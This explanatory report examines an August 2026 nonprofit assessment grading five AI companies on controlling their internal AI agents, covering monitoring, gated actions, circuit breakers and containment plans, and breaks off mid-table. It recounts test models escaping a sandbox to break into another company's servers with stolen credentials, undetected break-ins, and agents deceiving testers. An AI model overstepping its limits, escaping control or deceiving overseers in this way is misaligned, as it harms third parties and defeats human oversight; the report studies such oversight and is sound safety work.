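# The August 2026 study of how well five AI companies control their own systems

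## What is the study, and what does a reader need to know first?

In August 2026 the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards published its first assessment of how well Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI control the AI systems they build and run. Guidelight scored each company out of 5 on six practices, such as monitoring what its AI systems do and having a plan for shutting one down. No company scored above 3 on any practice.

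That same month, the news agency Reuters published a report by Deepa Seetharaman on a study that found serious gaps in how five AI companies monitor and oversee their own systems. This appears to be Guidelight's study, because the month, the number of companies and the subject all match. The day the study was published is less certain. Modern Action's *Frontier AI labs still won’t say how they’d contain a rogue model* (2026), dated 22 August, points to a story of the same name in the technology outlet TechCrunch. The headline fits one of Guidelight's six practices, so the assessment was probably public by then.

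Readers are most likely to confuse the August study with the AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Reuters has covered both. Reuters' *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025) was about the index's December 2025 edition, in which a panel of experts found that no company had a robust strategy for controlling the superintelligent systems they were racing to build. A newer edition came out in July 2026. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Anthropic came first in it with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) each got a C, and xAI came seventh with a failing grade. That edition ranked at least seven companies, while the August study covered five. The index is also much broader, and the main news from the July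 edition was that companies had weakened their safety pledges. Guidelight's August study looked only at the safety measures that have to work when a system is already misbehaving.

### Frontier models, and agents that act

All five companies make frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models are hard to oversee because they are general-purpose. The same model can draft a contract, find a bug in a program and plan a chemistry experiment, so nobody can list in advance everything it might do and test each item.

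An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks through software tools, with little human direction at each step. A model by itself only takes in text and puts out text, so an agent needs ordinary software to act on what the model writes. The model reads the task and writes a command, such as one to open a file or run a program. The software executes the command and returns the result, which the model reads before writing the next command. This repeats until the task is finished, which may take minutes or days. The software has usually executed a bad command before anyone looks at it, whereas a person still has to decide whether to follow a chatbot's bad advice.

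Companies that build agents have strong reasons to use them internally. Much of the work of making a new model is programming, such as preparing data, writing training code, setting up experiments and finding out why a run crashed. Agents are good at this kind of work, partly because a computer can check much of it by running the code. A company can also run thousands of copies at once, which matters if it is trying to stay ahead of its rivals, and it can use its newest model months before customers get it. A company's internal use of its own models, often before public release, is called internal deployment.

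### Why the risk starts before release

An AI agent working inside the company that built it can be dangerous before the model is released, for several reasons.

Unlike a customer's chatbot session, an agent that helps with research needs access to the company's code and computers, and sometimes to passwords and keys. That puts it close to the things a company would least want a misbehaving system to touch, including the code that trains the next model and the software that monitors the current one.

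Safeguards may also be weaker inside a company than outside it. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) quoted two research fellows, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who told Fortune that many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed." The remark gives no count and does not single out a company, but both fellows have written papers with leading researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic who would know.

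Companies sometimes have a good reason to remove a model's safeguards. Testers who want to learn how much damage a model could do in a cyberattack have to let it try. OpenAI was running an internal test like this in the case that dominated the summer's news. Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*, reported that the test began in a "highly isolated" environment with reduced guardrails. The models nonetheless got onto the internet and used stolen credentials to break into servers at another company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and tools.

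Zahra Timsah, who runs the AI governance company i-GENTIC AI, responded to the attack by calling for rigorous testing and better containment before AI systems reach the public. Timsah compared these protections to seat belts and brakes: "It should be there before the car starts driving." That seems right, but by that comparison the protections should be in place before testing, because the models that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested.

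The last reason is that fewer people are watching an internal agent. When a public product goes wrong, some of its many users complain, but only the company's own staff and tools can catch a problem with an internal agent. Anthropic's models also broke into other companies' systems during internal tests, and according to Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming*, this went unnoticed for months.

A company that runs many AI agents can't realistically have people check everything they do. Suppose it runs 10,000 agents and each takes 100 actions an hour, which makes a million actions an hour. A reviewer who spends ten seconds on each action gets through 360 an hour, so the company would need almost 2,800 people reading without a break. Instead, it can have another AI model scan the record and flag suspicious actions. If the scanner flags one action in a thousand, three people can just about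 keep up with the flags. The quality of the monitoring then depends almost entirely on how much the scanner misses, and the company will only know that if it has tested the scanner on misbehaviour it planted itself.

### Control and alignment

A company could try to prevent an attack like the one on Hugging Face through alignment or control. Alignment means giving a model the right goals, or at least getting it to behave as though it had them, so that it isn't inclined to break into other people's servers. Control, as the study uses the term, covers the practices by which a company detects, blocks and stops unwanted actions by its own AI systems, including break-ins by a model that is inclined to attempt them. A company can use both, just as a bank tries to hire honest cashiers and also counts the money.

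Researchers treat these as different problems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international research agenda, has one chapter on building trustworthy systems, from defining a system's purpose to checking that the finished system works as specified. A different chapter covers how to assess loss-of-control risk.

Control matters partly because companies can't yet reliably tell whether their alignment work has succeeded. A model that behaves well in every test may be well aligned, or it may behave differently once the situation changes, and the test results look the same either way. Control therefore starts from the assumption that the model is not aligned. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions* (2025), a developer should be able to show that using the model is safe enough "even if the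 model were trying to meaningfully undermine human control."

A control evaluation tests how well safeguards work against a model that misbehaves. The institute credits the idea to 2023 work by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. One team deliberately gets a model to misbehave while it does ordinary tasks. A second team runs the safeguards without being told which tasks contain the sabotage. The two teams then count how much of the misbehaviour got through and how much harmless work the safeguards held up. The method is attractive because nobody has to examine the model's internals to work out its goals. Its weakness is that it will overstate how well the safeguards work if a real model could devise a cleverer attack than the first team did.

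Few companies had published a plan for any of this when the institute checked in November 2025. Its table lists "No public control plan found" for at least three companies. Another told the institute in a survey that it had control measures for emergencies, but had no formal public plan. The gap was therefore already known when Guidelight asked about it nine months later.

Control has another advantage over alignment because it doesn't require anyone to settle why a model did what it did. Accounts of the Hugging Face attack differ a little on why the models did it. Ortutay and colleagues wrote that the models apparently went after Hugging Face for information they needed to carry out a task. AI Safety Newsletter's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* describes the escape as an attempt to cheat. It's debatable whether that counts as misalignment, the pursuit of aims or behaviour that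 the developers did not intend, or as too much zeal for an assignment that really was about hacking. Either way, a barrier between the test and the internet would have stopped the attack if it had held.

People disagree about how long control can keep working. It depends on the overseers, human or machine, being able to recognise misbehaviour, which gets harder as the models become more capable. Nate Soares, co-author of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, called the Hugging Face attack a warning shot "to not make them smarter." Anyone who shares that view will see better monitoring as a way to gain time at most. Others reply that companies are already running these agents, whatever happens later, and that the extra time is worth having.

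News coverage often uses "control" more loosely than this study does. In August Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unauthorised actions in its tests. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* described this as "a growing problem of control." That is fair as ordinary English, but the institute was observing what the agents did, while Guidelight was grading what the companies do. A company might catch a badly behaved model every time, or have a well-behaved model and no idea what it would do about a bad one.

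### The study among the events of summer 2026

The assessment came out after two months of negative news about AI agents, and in the same week that OpenAI announced its own slowdown.

- June: President Donald Trump signs an executive order creating a framework for federal vetting of powerful AI models.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announces that it has detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems, as AI Safety Newsletter recounts.
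- Week of 20 July: OpenAI discloses that its own models carried out the attack.
- 30 July: Anthropic's break-ins become public, in the same week that, as Transformer reports, over a thousand employees of frontier AI companies sign a statement warning that AI capabilities could outrun human control.
- 5 August: Stanciuc (2026), in *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*, reports the British findings, which include an attempt to trick a person into running malicious code.
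- About 22 August: Guidelight's assessment is out, and OpenAI's slowdown is public.

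## Who produced the study, and how independent are they?

Page Hedley, Guidelight's chief executive, and Steven Adler, its chief scientist, launched the organisation on 19 May 2026, about three months before the assessment came out. Both used to work at OpenAI, one of the five companies they now grade. Guidelight says it takes no money from AI companies or their staff. That removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but the founders have other ties to the companies, some of which could bias them in opposite directions.

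### The founders

Hedley advised OpenAI on policy and ethics in its early years, when it was still purely a nonprofit. OpenAI later set up a for-profit business under the nonprofit's control, and in 2025 it wanted to remove that control so it could raise more money. Fortune (2025) reported in April that OpenAI had to finish restructuring by December to receive the full $40 billion from a funding round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank. Hedley helped organise *Not For Private Gain*, an open letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan.

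Adler worked on safety at OpenAI for about four years and left in late 2024. The job included testing models for dangerous capabilities and working on the control of AI agents, which is close to what the August study grades.

Since then Adler has mostly written about how companies test their models. The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview with Adler, *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, links to several of these pieces. In one, Adler argues for a minimum testing period, so that a company racing a rival can't cut its safety tests to a few days. Another is about task-specific fine-tuning, in which testers train a model further on a dangerous task before measuring how well it does. This gives a better idea of what a determined attacker could get out of the model, because a model without the extra training may do badly on a task it could quickly learn. Adler also co-wrote a paper on "personhood credentials",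 which would let people prove online that they are human without revealing who they are.

Adler had a low opinion of the industry's safety practices well before grading them. In July 2025, Adler published a post titled "The inadequacy of today's AI safety practices" in the newsletter *Clear-Eyed AI*. Another post that month was titled "AI safety and progress don't have to be enemies", so Adler isn't opposed to the technology itself.

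### How a score is supposed to change a company

Guidelight writes a standard and publicly scores companies against it. It has no legal power and relies on the companies' staff, customers and investors to care about the score.

It started with standards for control and transparency, with capability testing to follow. Capability testing should show a company how much damage a model could do, control should limit that damage, and transparency lets outsiders see whether the company has tested the model or limited the damage.

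Guidelight also intends to revise its standards, and it will have to, because a safeguard that is good enough for this year's agents may be useless against next year's. But revisions make scores hard to compare over time. If a company drops from 3 to 2 after a revision, its safeguards may have got worse, or Guidelight may have made its standards stricter. Scoring the company under both versions would show which.

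The companies' staff are probably the audience most likely to respond. Frontier companies compete hard for a small number of researchers, and many of them are already worried, as the July statement signed by over a thousand employees showed. A low score on a particular practice also gives a company's safety team a specific problem to raise with its managers.

Customers have less reason to care how an AI company monitors its internal agents than how the agents they use themselves behave. A bank that uses an AI agent, for example, wants to know whether that agent will corrupt its records. The people an internal agent harms may not be customers.

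Investors have had one early chance to respond to this kind of pressure. Separately from the August assessment, Hedley and Adler wrote a report on xAI's safety practices for investors in SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, which had acquired xAI in February. Former OpenAI staff and several AI safety nonprofits also wrote to investors before SpaceX published its prospectus. According to JBizNews' *AI Safety Coalition Urges SpaceX Investors To Weigh xAI Risks Ahead Of IPO*, the signatories argued that the market might not be fully accounting for xAI's downsides. They wanted SpaceX to disclose more and noted that the company reportedly hoped to raise as much as $75 billion.

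SpaceX listed on 12 June and raised $75 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). The warnings didn't stop it from raising the full amount. That is not encouraging for Guidelight, but it is weak evidence that investors ignore safety, since xAI was only one part of what they were buying and nobody knows what the shares would have sold for without the warnings.

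The prospectus contained a good deal of information about xAI. Swift (2026), in *SpaceX US securities filing reveals xAI details, insight into AI regulatory risks*, found "unvarnished disclosures" about the legal and regulatory risks around xAI's chatbot, Grok. But four days after the listing, a shareholder group, SOC Investment Group, complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that SpaceX's paperwork left out the departure of xAI's co-founders after the acquisition. Investors can't learn from chatbot lawsuits or founder departures whether xAI could stop a misbehaving agent, which is the sort of question that Guidelight's standard covers.

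Guidelight may also have to compete with a standard written by the companies. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, reported in September that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had discussed forming such a body. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against the idea. If the three companies go ahead, they could respond to a poor Guidelight score with a good one from their own body, and most customers would struggle to judge between the two. Miles Brundage, another former OpenAI employee, wants outside auditors instead. He founded the nonprofit AVERI in January to push for them (Fortune, 2026).

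### Money

Guidelight refuses company money, so it avoids the conflict of interest that credit-rating agencies have because the firms they rate also pay them. If a tenth of Guidelight's budget came from OpenAI, Guidelight would have an obvious reason to go easy on the company.

By contrast, FAR.AI, another AI safety nonprofit, does paid work for companies that build frontier models. It explains in *We are committed to transparency* that it charges market rates where practical so that it doesn't subsidise them. It says it has "strict independence safeguards" for this work. Paid work can give an organisation a close look at a company's systems. Guidelight doesn't do such work, and it can't compel a company to show it anything. This could favour companies that publish a lot over companies that have good safeguards but don't publicise them.

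A ban on money from AI companies and their staff also doesn't, by itself, rule out money from their investors. This matters more in AI safety than in most fields because two of the largest donors to AI safety work, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, invested early in Anthropic. A grader that relied on donors like these might hesitate to give Anthropic a bad score, even if no donor mentioned it. To check Guidelight for this bias, a reader needs to know who its donors are and which shares they hold. Posting annual tax returns, as FAR.AI does, is good practice but would only partly help here, because the public copies usually leave out donors' names.

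### Ties to OpenAI

Adler still owns equity in OpenAI, which in theory is a reason to score OpenAI generously and its rivals harshly. The financial incentive is probably small, because one nonprofit's score is unlikely to change OpenAI's value much.

Equity can also give a company leverage over its critics. Until May 2024, OpenAI had departing staff sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. It dropped the practice after the news site Vox exposed it. Adler left later that year and has since criticised OpenAI in public, so the equity evidently hasn't stopped him from speaking out.

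If anything, a reader might worry that Guidelight's two founders hold a grudge against OpenAI. Both have publicly accused the company of putting money ahead of its mission, and they now score how carefully it handles its most dangerous systems. Adler was one of twelve former employees who asked a federal judge in 2025 to hear their views in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In their brief, they accused the company of abandoning its nonprofit roots and betraying the mission that had drawn them there, according to Fortune's April report. Hedley had also campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring.

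I wouldn't assume that the equity and the grudge cancel out.

Readers can check the scores, though they can't measure either motive from outside. Guidelight publishes its standard and scores six practices separately, which makes its results much easier to dispute than a single overall grade. OpenAI can challenge any one score by pointing to a safeguard that Guidelight overlooked.

### The report on xAI

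The report for SpaceX investors is a possible source of bias against xAI, because people who have warned investors about a company's safety practices would find it awkward to give that company a good score later. The brief Adler signed in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI complicates this a little, because it helped Musk, who controls xAI. But the brief was about OpenAI's legal structure, so it doesn't suggest that Adler favors xAI's safety work.

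Others criticised xAI on the same grounds before Guidelight existed. In July 2025, Fortune (2025) quoted Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who called xAI's lack of safety reporting "reckless". Marks works for a competitor, so his criticism is not neutral evidence either.

A better check is to compare Guidelight's scores with those of graders who had no part in the investor report. In the December 2025 edition of Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), the overall scores, on the scale of American college grades, were:

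| Company | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | C |
| xAI | 1.17 | D |
| Meta | 1.10 | D |

xAI was far behind the leading three and about level with Meta. It even matched Google DeepMind on information sharing, where both got a C and Meta got a D-. A low score for xAI from Guidelight is therefore no sign of bias. A score far below Meta's would deserve a closer look, though the index covers much more than control and xAI's practices may have changed since.

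### A shared outlook

Agreement between the two sets of graders would be more reassuring if their backgrounds were less alike. AI safety is a small field, and many of its researchers have passed through the same few institutions. Joseph Kwon, who works on standards and assessments at Guidelight, is a typical case. *Joseph Kwon (Joe)*, a profile from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists earlier work at Forethought and GovAI, which both research the risks and governance of advanced AI, and at LG AI Research and MIT.

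Anthropic hires heavily from this field, so Guidelight's staff are likely to have more friends there than at Meta or xAI. They may also find Anthropic's way of describing its safety work more familiar, and so easier to believe.

The shared outlook probably affects what Guidelight measures more than how it scores any one company. Guidelight's staff think it is worth asking whether a company has a plan for a model that tries to subvert control. Someone who considers that possibility remote could accept every score and still think Guidelight had graded the companies on the wrong things.

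## What did the study count as control, and how did it score the companies?

Guidelight's August assessment graded six practices from its broader Control standard: logging what AI systems do inside the company, measuring how much misbehaviour the monitoring catches, requiring a check before high-risk actions, halting activity when too much of it looks wrong, letting outsiders review the controls, and having a plan for a model that tries to subvert them. Some of these depend on others. For example, a company can't halt its agents after a surge of warnings if nothing produces warnings.

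### Logging and monitor efficacy

The study defines monitoring as logging internal AI activity and scanning the logs for signs of misbehaviour. For an agent, a useful log would include the task, every command the model wrote and the result of each command. A company that doesn't scan its logs may not notice misbehaviour for months, and if it has no logs, it can't work out when the misbehaviour began.

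Logging guards against misbehaviour that nobody knows about. Adler argued for it in April 2025, a year before Guidelight existed, because AI companies use their own models to secure the systems those models run on. The summer's break-ins supported his argument. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, OpenAI took several days to realise that its models were loose on the internet, and Anthropic found its own break-ins, which went back as far as April, only when it looked for them. A company probably couldn't run that kind of search without records. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) made the general point in December that companies can't contain activity they can't see.

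A company with a strong case for a high score would publish how much of its internal AI activity it records, which uses it leaves out, and how quickly a person or a program reads the record. OpenAI has published some of this. In *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, the blogger miclchen summarises a March 2026 post in which OpenAI described how it monitored its internal coding agents. Less than 0.1% of the coding traffic went unmonitored, mostly from custom or local setups. A model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, read the full history of each session, including the agent's written reasoning, within 30 minutes of the session's end.

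That is a lot of detail by the industry's standards, but no company scored above 3 out of 5 on logging or anything else, so the top of the scale must be hard to reach. One possible reason is that the figure covers coding traffic, and a company may also use its models for other work.

Coverage also doesn't measure how good the monitor is. A monitor could read every session and miss most of what is wrong in them. The study therefore includes a practice called monitor efficacy, which is how much misbehaviour the monitoring catches, as measured by tests. This guards against false confidence. Similarly, a smoke alarm has to be tested with real smoke to show that it detects smoke, because pressing the button only shows that the siren works.

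A control evaluation tests a monitor by planting misbehaviour and counting how much of it the monitor catches. If a company plants 200 cases and the monitor catches 180, or 90%, the true catch rate on cases like these is probably between about 85% and 93%. If the company plants only 20 cases and the monitor catches 18, the measured rate is also 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%. Companies should therefore publish the number of tests along with the result.

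The false alarm rate matters as much as the catch rate. In the earlier example, a company's agents perform a million actions an hour. If ten of those actions are bad, a monitor that catches 90% of bad actions and wrongly flags one harmless action in a thousand will produce about 1,009 flags an hour, of which nine are real. The staff who read the flags will spend more than 99% of their time on harmless actions. A company could raise its catch rate by flagging far more actions, which would improve the published figure but leave its staff unable to keep up. Good evidence would therefore include the catch rate, the false alarm rate, the kinds of misbehaviour the company planted, and a fresh test for each new model.

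### Gated actions and circuit-breaking

A monitor that reads a session within half an hour of its end can show what happened, but it runs too late to stop an agent from deleting a database. To prevent that, a company needs gated actions, which are high-risk actions that an AI system may take only after a check approves them. Many small charities have a similar rule for large cheques. The treasurer can write one, but the bank won't pay it without a second signature.

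Gating is for actions whose harm would be impossible or very hard to undo. Sensible candidates include deleting important data, sending files outside the company and changing the code that trains the next model. Stanford Law School's *From Logging to Transparency* (2026), which matches mechanisms for controlling agents to legal and ethical principles, lists a human approval gate for sensitive actions and "dual control" for high-risk categories.

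The hard part is choosing which actions to gate. If the company with a million actions an hour gated all of them, it would again need thousands of reviewers. If it gated one in 10,000, about nine people could handle the 100 requests an hour, at five minutes each. A company that wanted full marks would have to publish which categories it gates and who or what approves the requests. It should also say what happens when no answer arrives, because a gate that opens by default after ten minutes only delays the action. Figures on how often the check refuses requests would also help, because a check that has never refused one means either that the agents are behaving very well or that nobody is reading the requests.

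Gates deal with one action at a time, while circuit-breaking halts or restricts AI activity after a surge of flagged misbehaviour. It works like a household circuit breaker, which cuts the power when a faulty appliance draws too much current, before anyone knows which appliance is to blame.

This kind of failure spreads while staff are still investigating the first case. The danger is greater with AI agents than with human employees because a company may be running thousands of copies of the same model, and whatever made one misbehave could affect the rest. Stanford Law School's list has separate entries for kill switches and rate limits. The study's definition allows for both, since a company may want to slow its agents or remove some of their access without stopping everything.

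A breaker needs a threshold fixed in advance, and choosing one isn't easy. Suppose the monitor normally produces 1,000 false alarms an hour. Even if those alarms are independent of one another, the number will vary by about 30 either way, so a breaker set at 1,050 would trip more than once a day by chance, and staff would soon see it as a nuisance. A breaker set at 10,000 would almost never trip by accident, but it would also miss a serious incident that produced 3,000 real flags. The company can do better by counting only the most serious flags, or only those a person has confirmed, though confirmation takes time.

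The best evidence would be the threshold itself, a description of what stops when it is reached, the role that can restart the agents, and the date of the last drill. A company might reasonably want to keep the exact threshold private, but it could still disclose that it has one and publish the results of a drill.

### Third-party review

In a third-party review, an outside organisation examines a company's controls, much as a hygiene inspector examines a restaurant's kitchen. Customers want that inspection even if the chef keeps the kitchen clean and is honest about it.

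The practice guards against a company misleading the public or, more often, itself. Staff who built a monitor know which tests it should pass and may not think of others. They may also be under pressure to find that it works, particularly if a negative result would delay a new model.

An outside review can range from reading a draft report and sending comments to spending months inside the company's systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines an audit strictly, as rigorous verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its practices against relevant standards, with "deep, secure access to non-public information." It divides audits into four assurance levels, from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous verification that should hold up even if someone is trying to deceive the auditor. It also finds that even the best current outside assessments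 of AI companies lack features that are normal in older industries, such as extensive use of non-public information.

A company shouldn't get a high score just for announcing that it "worked with external experts". Readers would need to know who the reviewers were, which of the controls they examined, what access they had, what they found wrong and whether the company could edit the findings. Guidelight's own assessment isn't an audit by the definition in *Frontier AI Auditing*, because Guidelight worked from public material. It can tell that a review took place and whether the published account is any good, but it can't do the review itself.

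### The containment plan

A containment plan is a protocol fixed in advance for restricting or shutting down a model found trying to subvert control. Circuit-breaking can also end with a model switched off, but a circuit breaker responds to a number and may trip because of a bug in the monitor, in which case work resumes soon afterward. A company uses a containment plan when it has concluded that a particular model is working against its overseers, and it may never put that model back into use.

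Food companies keep plans like this for recalls. When a batch of baby formula turns out to be contaminated, the manufacturer should already know which shops have it, who can order the recall and how to reach the parents who bought it.

An AI company without a plan would face a similar but harder scramble. The model may be running in many places and doing work that people depend on, including work on the company's own security. It may also be the most valuable thing the company owns. Managers deciding whether to shut it down would be under commercial pressure to conclude that the evidence isn't strong enough yet. Setting the criteria before anyone knows which model they will apply to reduces that pressure.

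A complete public plan would set out what evidence triggers it, who has the authority to act, and who takes over if that person is unavailable. It would list the steps, from cutting the model's access to dealing with its other copies and any work it has already done. It would also give the conditions for turning the model back on. Evidence that the company had rehearsed the plan would make it more believable.

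A company deserves some credit for having paused things in the past, but that doesn't replace a plan. According to the Center for AI Safety, OpenAI said on 7 August that it was pausing internal deployments of a model called Astra that didn't meet new, stricter security standards. This shows that OpenAI can choose to restrict its own use of a model, but not what it would do about a model caught resisting its overseers, or who would decide.

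Containment was also the finding that the trade press picked up. SecureWorld's *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Exposes a Real AI Containment Gap* reported that few of the top laboratories had published plans for shutting down a model that resists human control. It contrasted this finding, which anyone can check now, with predictions of human extinction, which nobody can test in the near term.

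### What the six practices leave out

Other lists of controls for AI agents are longer. The companion report to Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) has ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Auditability corresponds fairly well to what Guidelight scored as logging, interruptibility to circuit-breaking and containment, and human oversight to gating. The report's first principle is least privilege, an old rule in computer security that a user or program should have only the access its task requires. The second is traceable identity, the ability to tell which agent did something and on whose behalf. Another covers the stability of systems in which many agents interact. The August assessment does not score any of these last three separately.

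None of the six practices directly covers sandboxing, which means running an agent in a closed environment with no route to the outside. Stanford Law School lists it beside logging and kill switches. The omission is surprising because the barrier that failed before the attack on Hugging Face was a sandbox. A company could have built much better sandboxes since then and received no direct credit for them.

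There is a case for the shorter list, though, because a grader restricted to public evidence can better assess practices that companies can describe publicly. Sandboxes and access rules consist of thousands of technical settings, and a company can't publish most of them without helping attackers. It can much more easily publish a catch rate, a list of gated categories or a containment plan.

A short list also makes a serious gap more visible in the total score. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed the safety policies of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria, covering how they identify, analyse, treat and govern risk. The average criterion contributes about 1.5% of the result, so having no plan for shutting down a model could barely lower a company's score. With six equally weighted practices, each contributes almost 17%.

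### How Guidelight scored the evidence

Guidelight counted only evidence that was public by 18 August 2026. OpenAI published its March post on monitoring and its announcement about Astra before that date. Anything a company published later could count only in the next assessment.

Two members of Guidelight's staff scored the companies independently, a standard precaution in research that depends on judgement. If they had worked together, the more confident one might have persuaded the other before the other had formed a view, hiding any disagreement. Where their scores differed, a third person helped to settle the score. This procedure catches carelessness and eccentric readings, but it is less likely to catch assumptions that the whole staff shares.

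The companies could also correct errors or disclose more. This protected them if a scorer had overlooked a document. It also gave them a reason to publish more, because under the evidence rule a company could get credit for a private safeguard only by making something about it public.

The Future of Life Institute does this differently for its AI Safety Index. Fortune (2025) reported in December that the index's expert panel looked at public material and at answers to a survey, which five of the eight companies had filled in. A survey can bring out safeguards that a company has never written about, but readers have to trust the answers, and companies that ignore the survey are at a disadvantage. Under Guidelight's rule, a reader who doubts a score can look up the documents the scorers used, though those documents may not be a fair test of what companies do.

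Scorers working from documents also have to separate what a company does from what it says it would do. In an earlier check of companies' internal monitoring, the Future of Life Institute used separate rows for stated plans and safeguards already in place. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which links a model's dangerous capabilities to required safeguards, called for safeguards against misalignment in large-scale internal deployment once a model reached a "High" rating for cybersecurity. An appendix suggested some, including a monitor AI that supervises what agents do, but the institute noted that the framework didn't specify which safeguard OpenAI would use. That commitment is worth something, but the March post is stronger evidence because it described a monitor that was already running.

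### From a score to a letter grade

Each practice gets a score from 0 to 5, based on how much of it the evidence supports. Only public evidence counts, so a company that scores 0 may still have the safeguard if the scorers found nothing public that deserved credit. The scale below illustrates how monitor efficacy could be scored, and its wording is not Guidelight's.

| Score | What the company has made public |
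|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing about how well its monitoring works |
| 1 | A statement that it tests its monitoring |
| 2 | A description of the tests, without results |
| 3 | Results for some of its agents or some kinds of misbehaviour |
| 4 | Results for all its main internal uses, including misses and false alarms |
| 5 | The same for every new model, in enough detail for outsiders to judge the tests |

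Suppose a company planted 200 cases of misbehaviour in the records of its coding agents, and its monitor caught 180. It published a report on the test in June, before the 18 August cutoff, so the report counts. The first scorer gives it a 3 because it contains real results but covers only coding agents. The second scorer gives it a 2 because it barely describes the planted misbehaviour, and catching 90% of very obvious cases wouldn't mean much. The third person reads both sets of notes. The company sees the draft and points to a technical appendix on its website that describes the planted cases, some of which are subtle. This answers the second scorer's objection, so the score is 3. A 4 would require results for the company's other agents.

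Guidelight weights the six scores equally, so the overall result is their average. If the imaginary company's other scores were 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1, its total would be 12 and its average 2.0.

The last step turns the average into a letter grade. The grades reported for Guidelight's assessment fit the usual American grade-point scale, with each average rounded down to the nearest letter, though Guidelight is not known to have stated this rule. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) uses the same scale, on which an A+ is worth 4.3, an A 4.0, an A- 3.7, a B+ 3.3 and so on down to 0 for an F. The index also seems to round down, since its December 2025 edition gave Anthropic a C+ for a score of 2.67, which is much closer to the 2.7 of a B-.

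If Guidelight's scores are whole numbers, the rule works out as follows.

| Grade | Lowest average | Points needed out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 24 |
| B | 3.0 | 18 |
| B- | 2.7 | 17 |
| C+ | 2.3 | 14 |
| C | 2.0 | 12 |
| C- | 1.7 | 11 |
| D+ | 1.3 | 8 |
| D | 1.0 | 6 |
| D- | 0.7 | 5 |

The imaginary company gets a C. If the second scorer's 2 had stood, the total would have been 11 and the grade a C-, so a disagreement about one appendix can change a company's letter grade.

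The letter grades are generous in one respect, in that a company could get the top grade without full marks, because Guidelight's scale goes up to 5 while the grade-point scale stops at 4.3. A company that scores 3 out of 5 on everything gets a B, although 60% would be close to failing in many American classrooms. Since no company scored above 3 on any practice, a B was the best grade any of the five could have received.

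Averaging also wrongly treats the practices as interchangeable. A company with a 5 for logging and a 0 for monitor efficacy gets the same total as one with a 3 and a 2. The first company keeps a complete record of what its agents do but has given the public no reason to think it would notice a problem in that record.

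## What scores did the five companies get, and would other weights change them?

Anthropic and OpenAI tied for first with an average of 2.50 out of 5, a C+. Google came third with a D+, and xAI and Meta were well behind. The two leaders had very different individual scores, with OpenAI getting a 3 for its containment plan and Anthropic getting a 0.

| Company | Containment plan (out of 5) | Other five practices (out of 25) | Total (out of 30) | Average | Grade |
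|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0 | 15 | 15 | 2.50 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 3 | 12 | 15 | 2.50 | C+ |
| Google | 2 | 7 | 9 | 1.50 | D+ |
| xAI | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0.83 | D- |
| Meta | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0.67 | F |

The mean of all 30 scores was 1.6. Twenty-two were 2 or lower, including seven zeros, and none was a 4 or a 5. These figures come from summaries of Guidelight's scorecard, so an error in a summary would carry over into the calculations below. The mean does match the five companies' totals, which add up to 48 points across the 30 scores.

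If the scores are whole numbers, readers can also work out most of the individual scores behind the top two totals. Anthropic has 15 points from the five practices other than containment, and no company scored above 3 on any practice, so Anthropic must have scored 3 on all five.

OpenAI's six scores can be worked out from the totals. If 22 of the 30 scores were 2 or lower and none was above 3, exactly eight were 3s. Anthropic has five of those and OpenAI has one for its containment plan, which leaves two. OpenAI must have both, because its other five scores add up to 12, and one 3 and four 2s would make only 11. So OpenAI has three 3s and three 2s.

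That accounts for every 3 on the scorecard, so Google, xAI and Meta didn't get above 2 on any practice. Anthropic has one of the seven zeros, OpenAI has none, and Google can have at most one, because a second would bring its total below 9. At least five therefore belong to xAI and Meta, which have only 12 scores between them. For these two companies, the public record is close to empty on almost half of what Guidelight asked about.

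A company that matched Anthropic on five practices and OpenAI on containment would score 3 on all six, for a total of 18 points out of 30 and a B. Anthropic could reach that total by publishing a containment plan as good as OpenAI's. To score higher, a company would have to publish something that none of the five has published so far.

### Can the companies see more than they can stop?

Logging and third-party review had the highest reported averages, at 1.8, while containment plans averaged 1.2. Companies therefore appear able to see more of what their systems do than they have shown they can stop. If so, a company could watch an agent do damage and have no agreed way to stop it, which would be worrying.

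But the gap between 1.8 and 1.2 is only three points spread over five companies, and one company accounts for all of it.

| Practice | Average, all five companies | Average without Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
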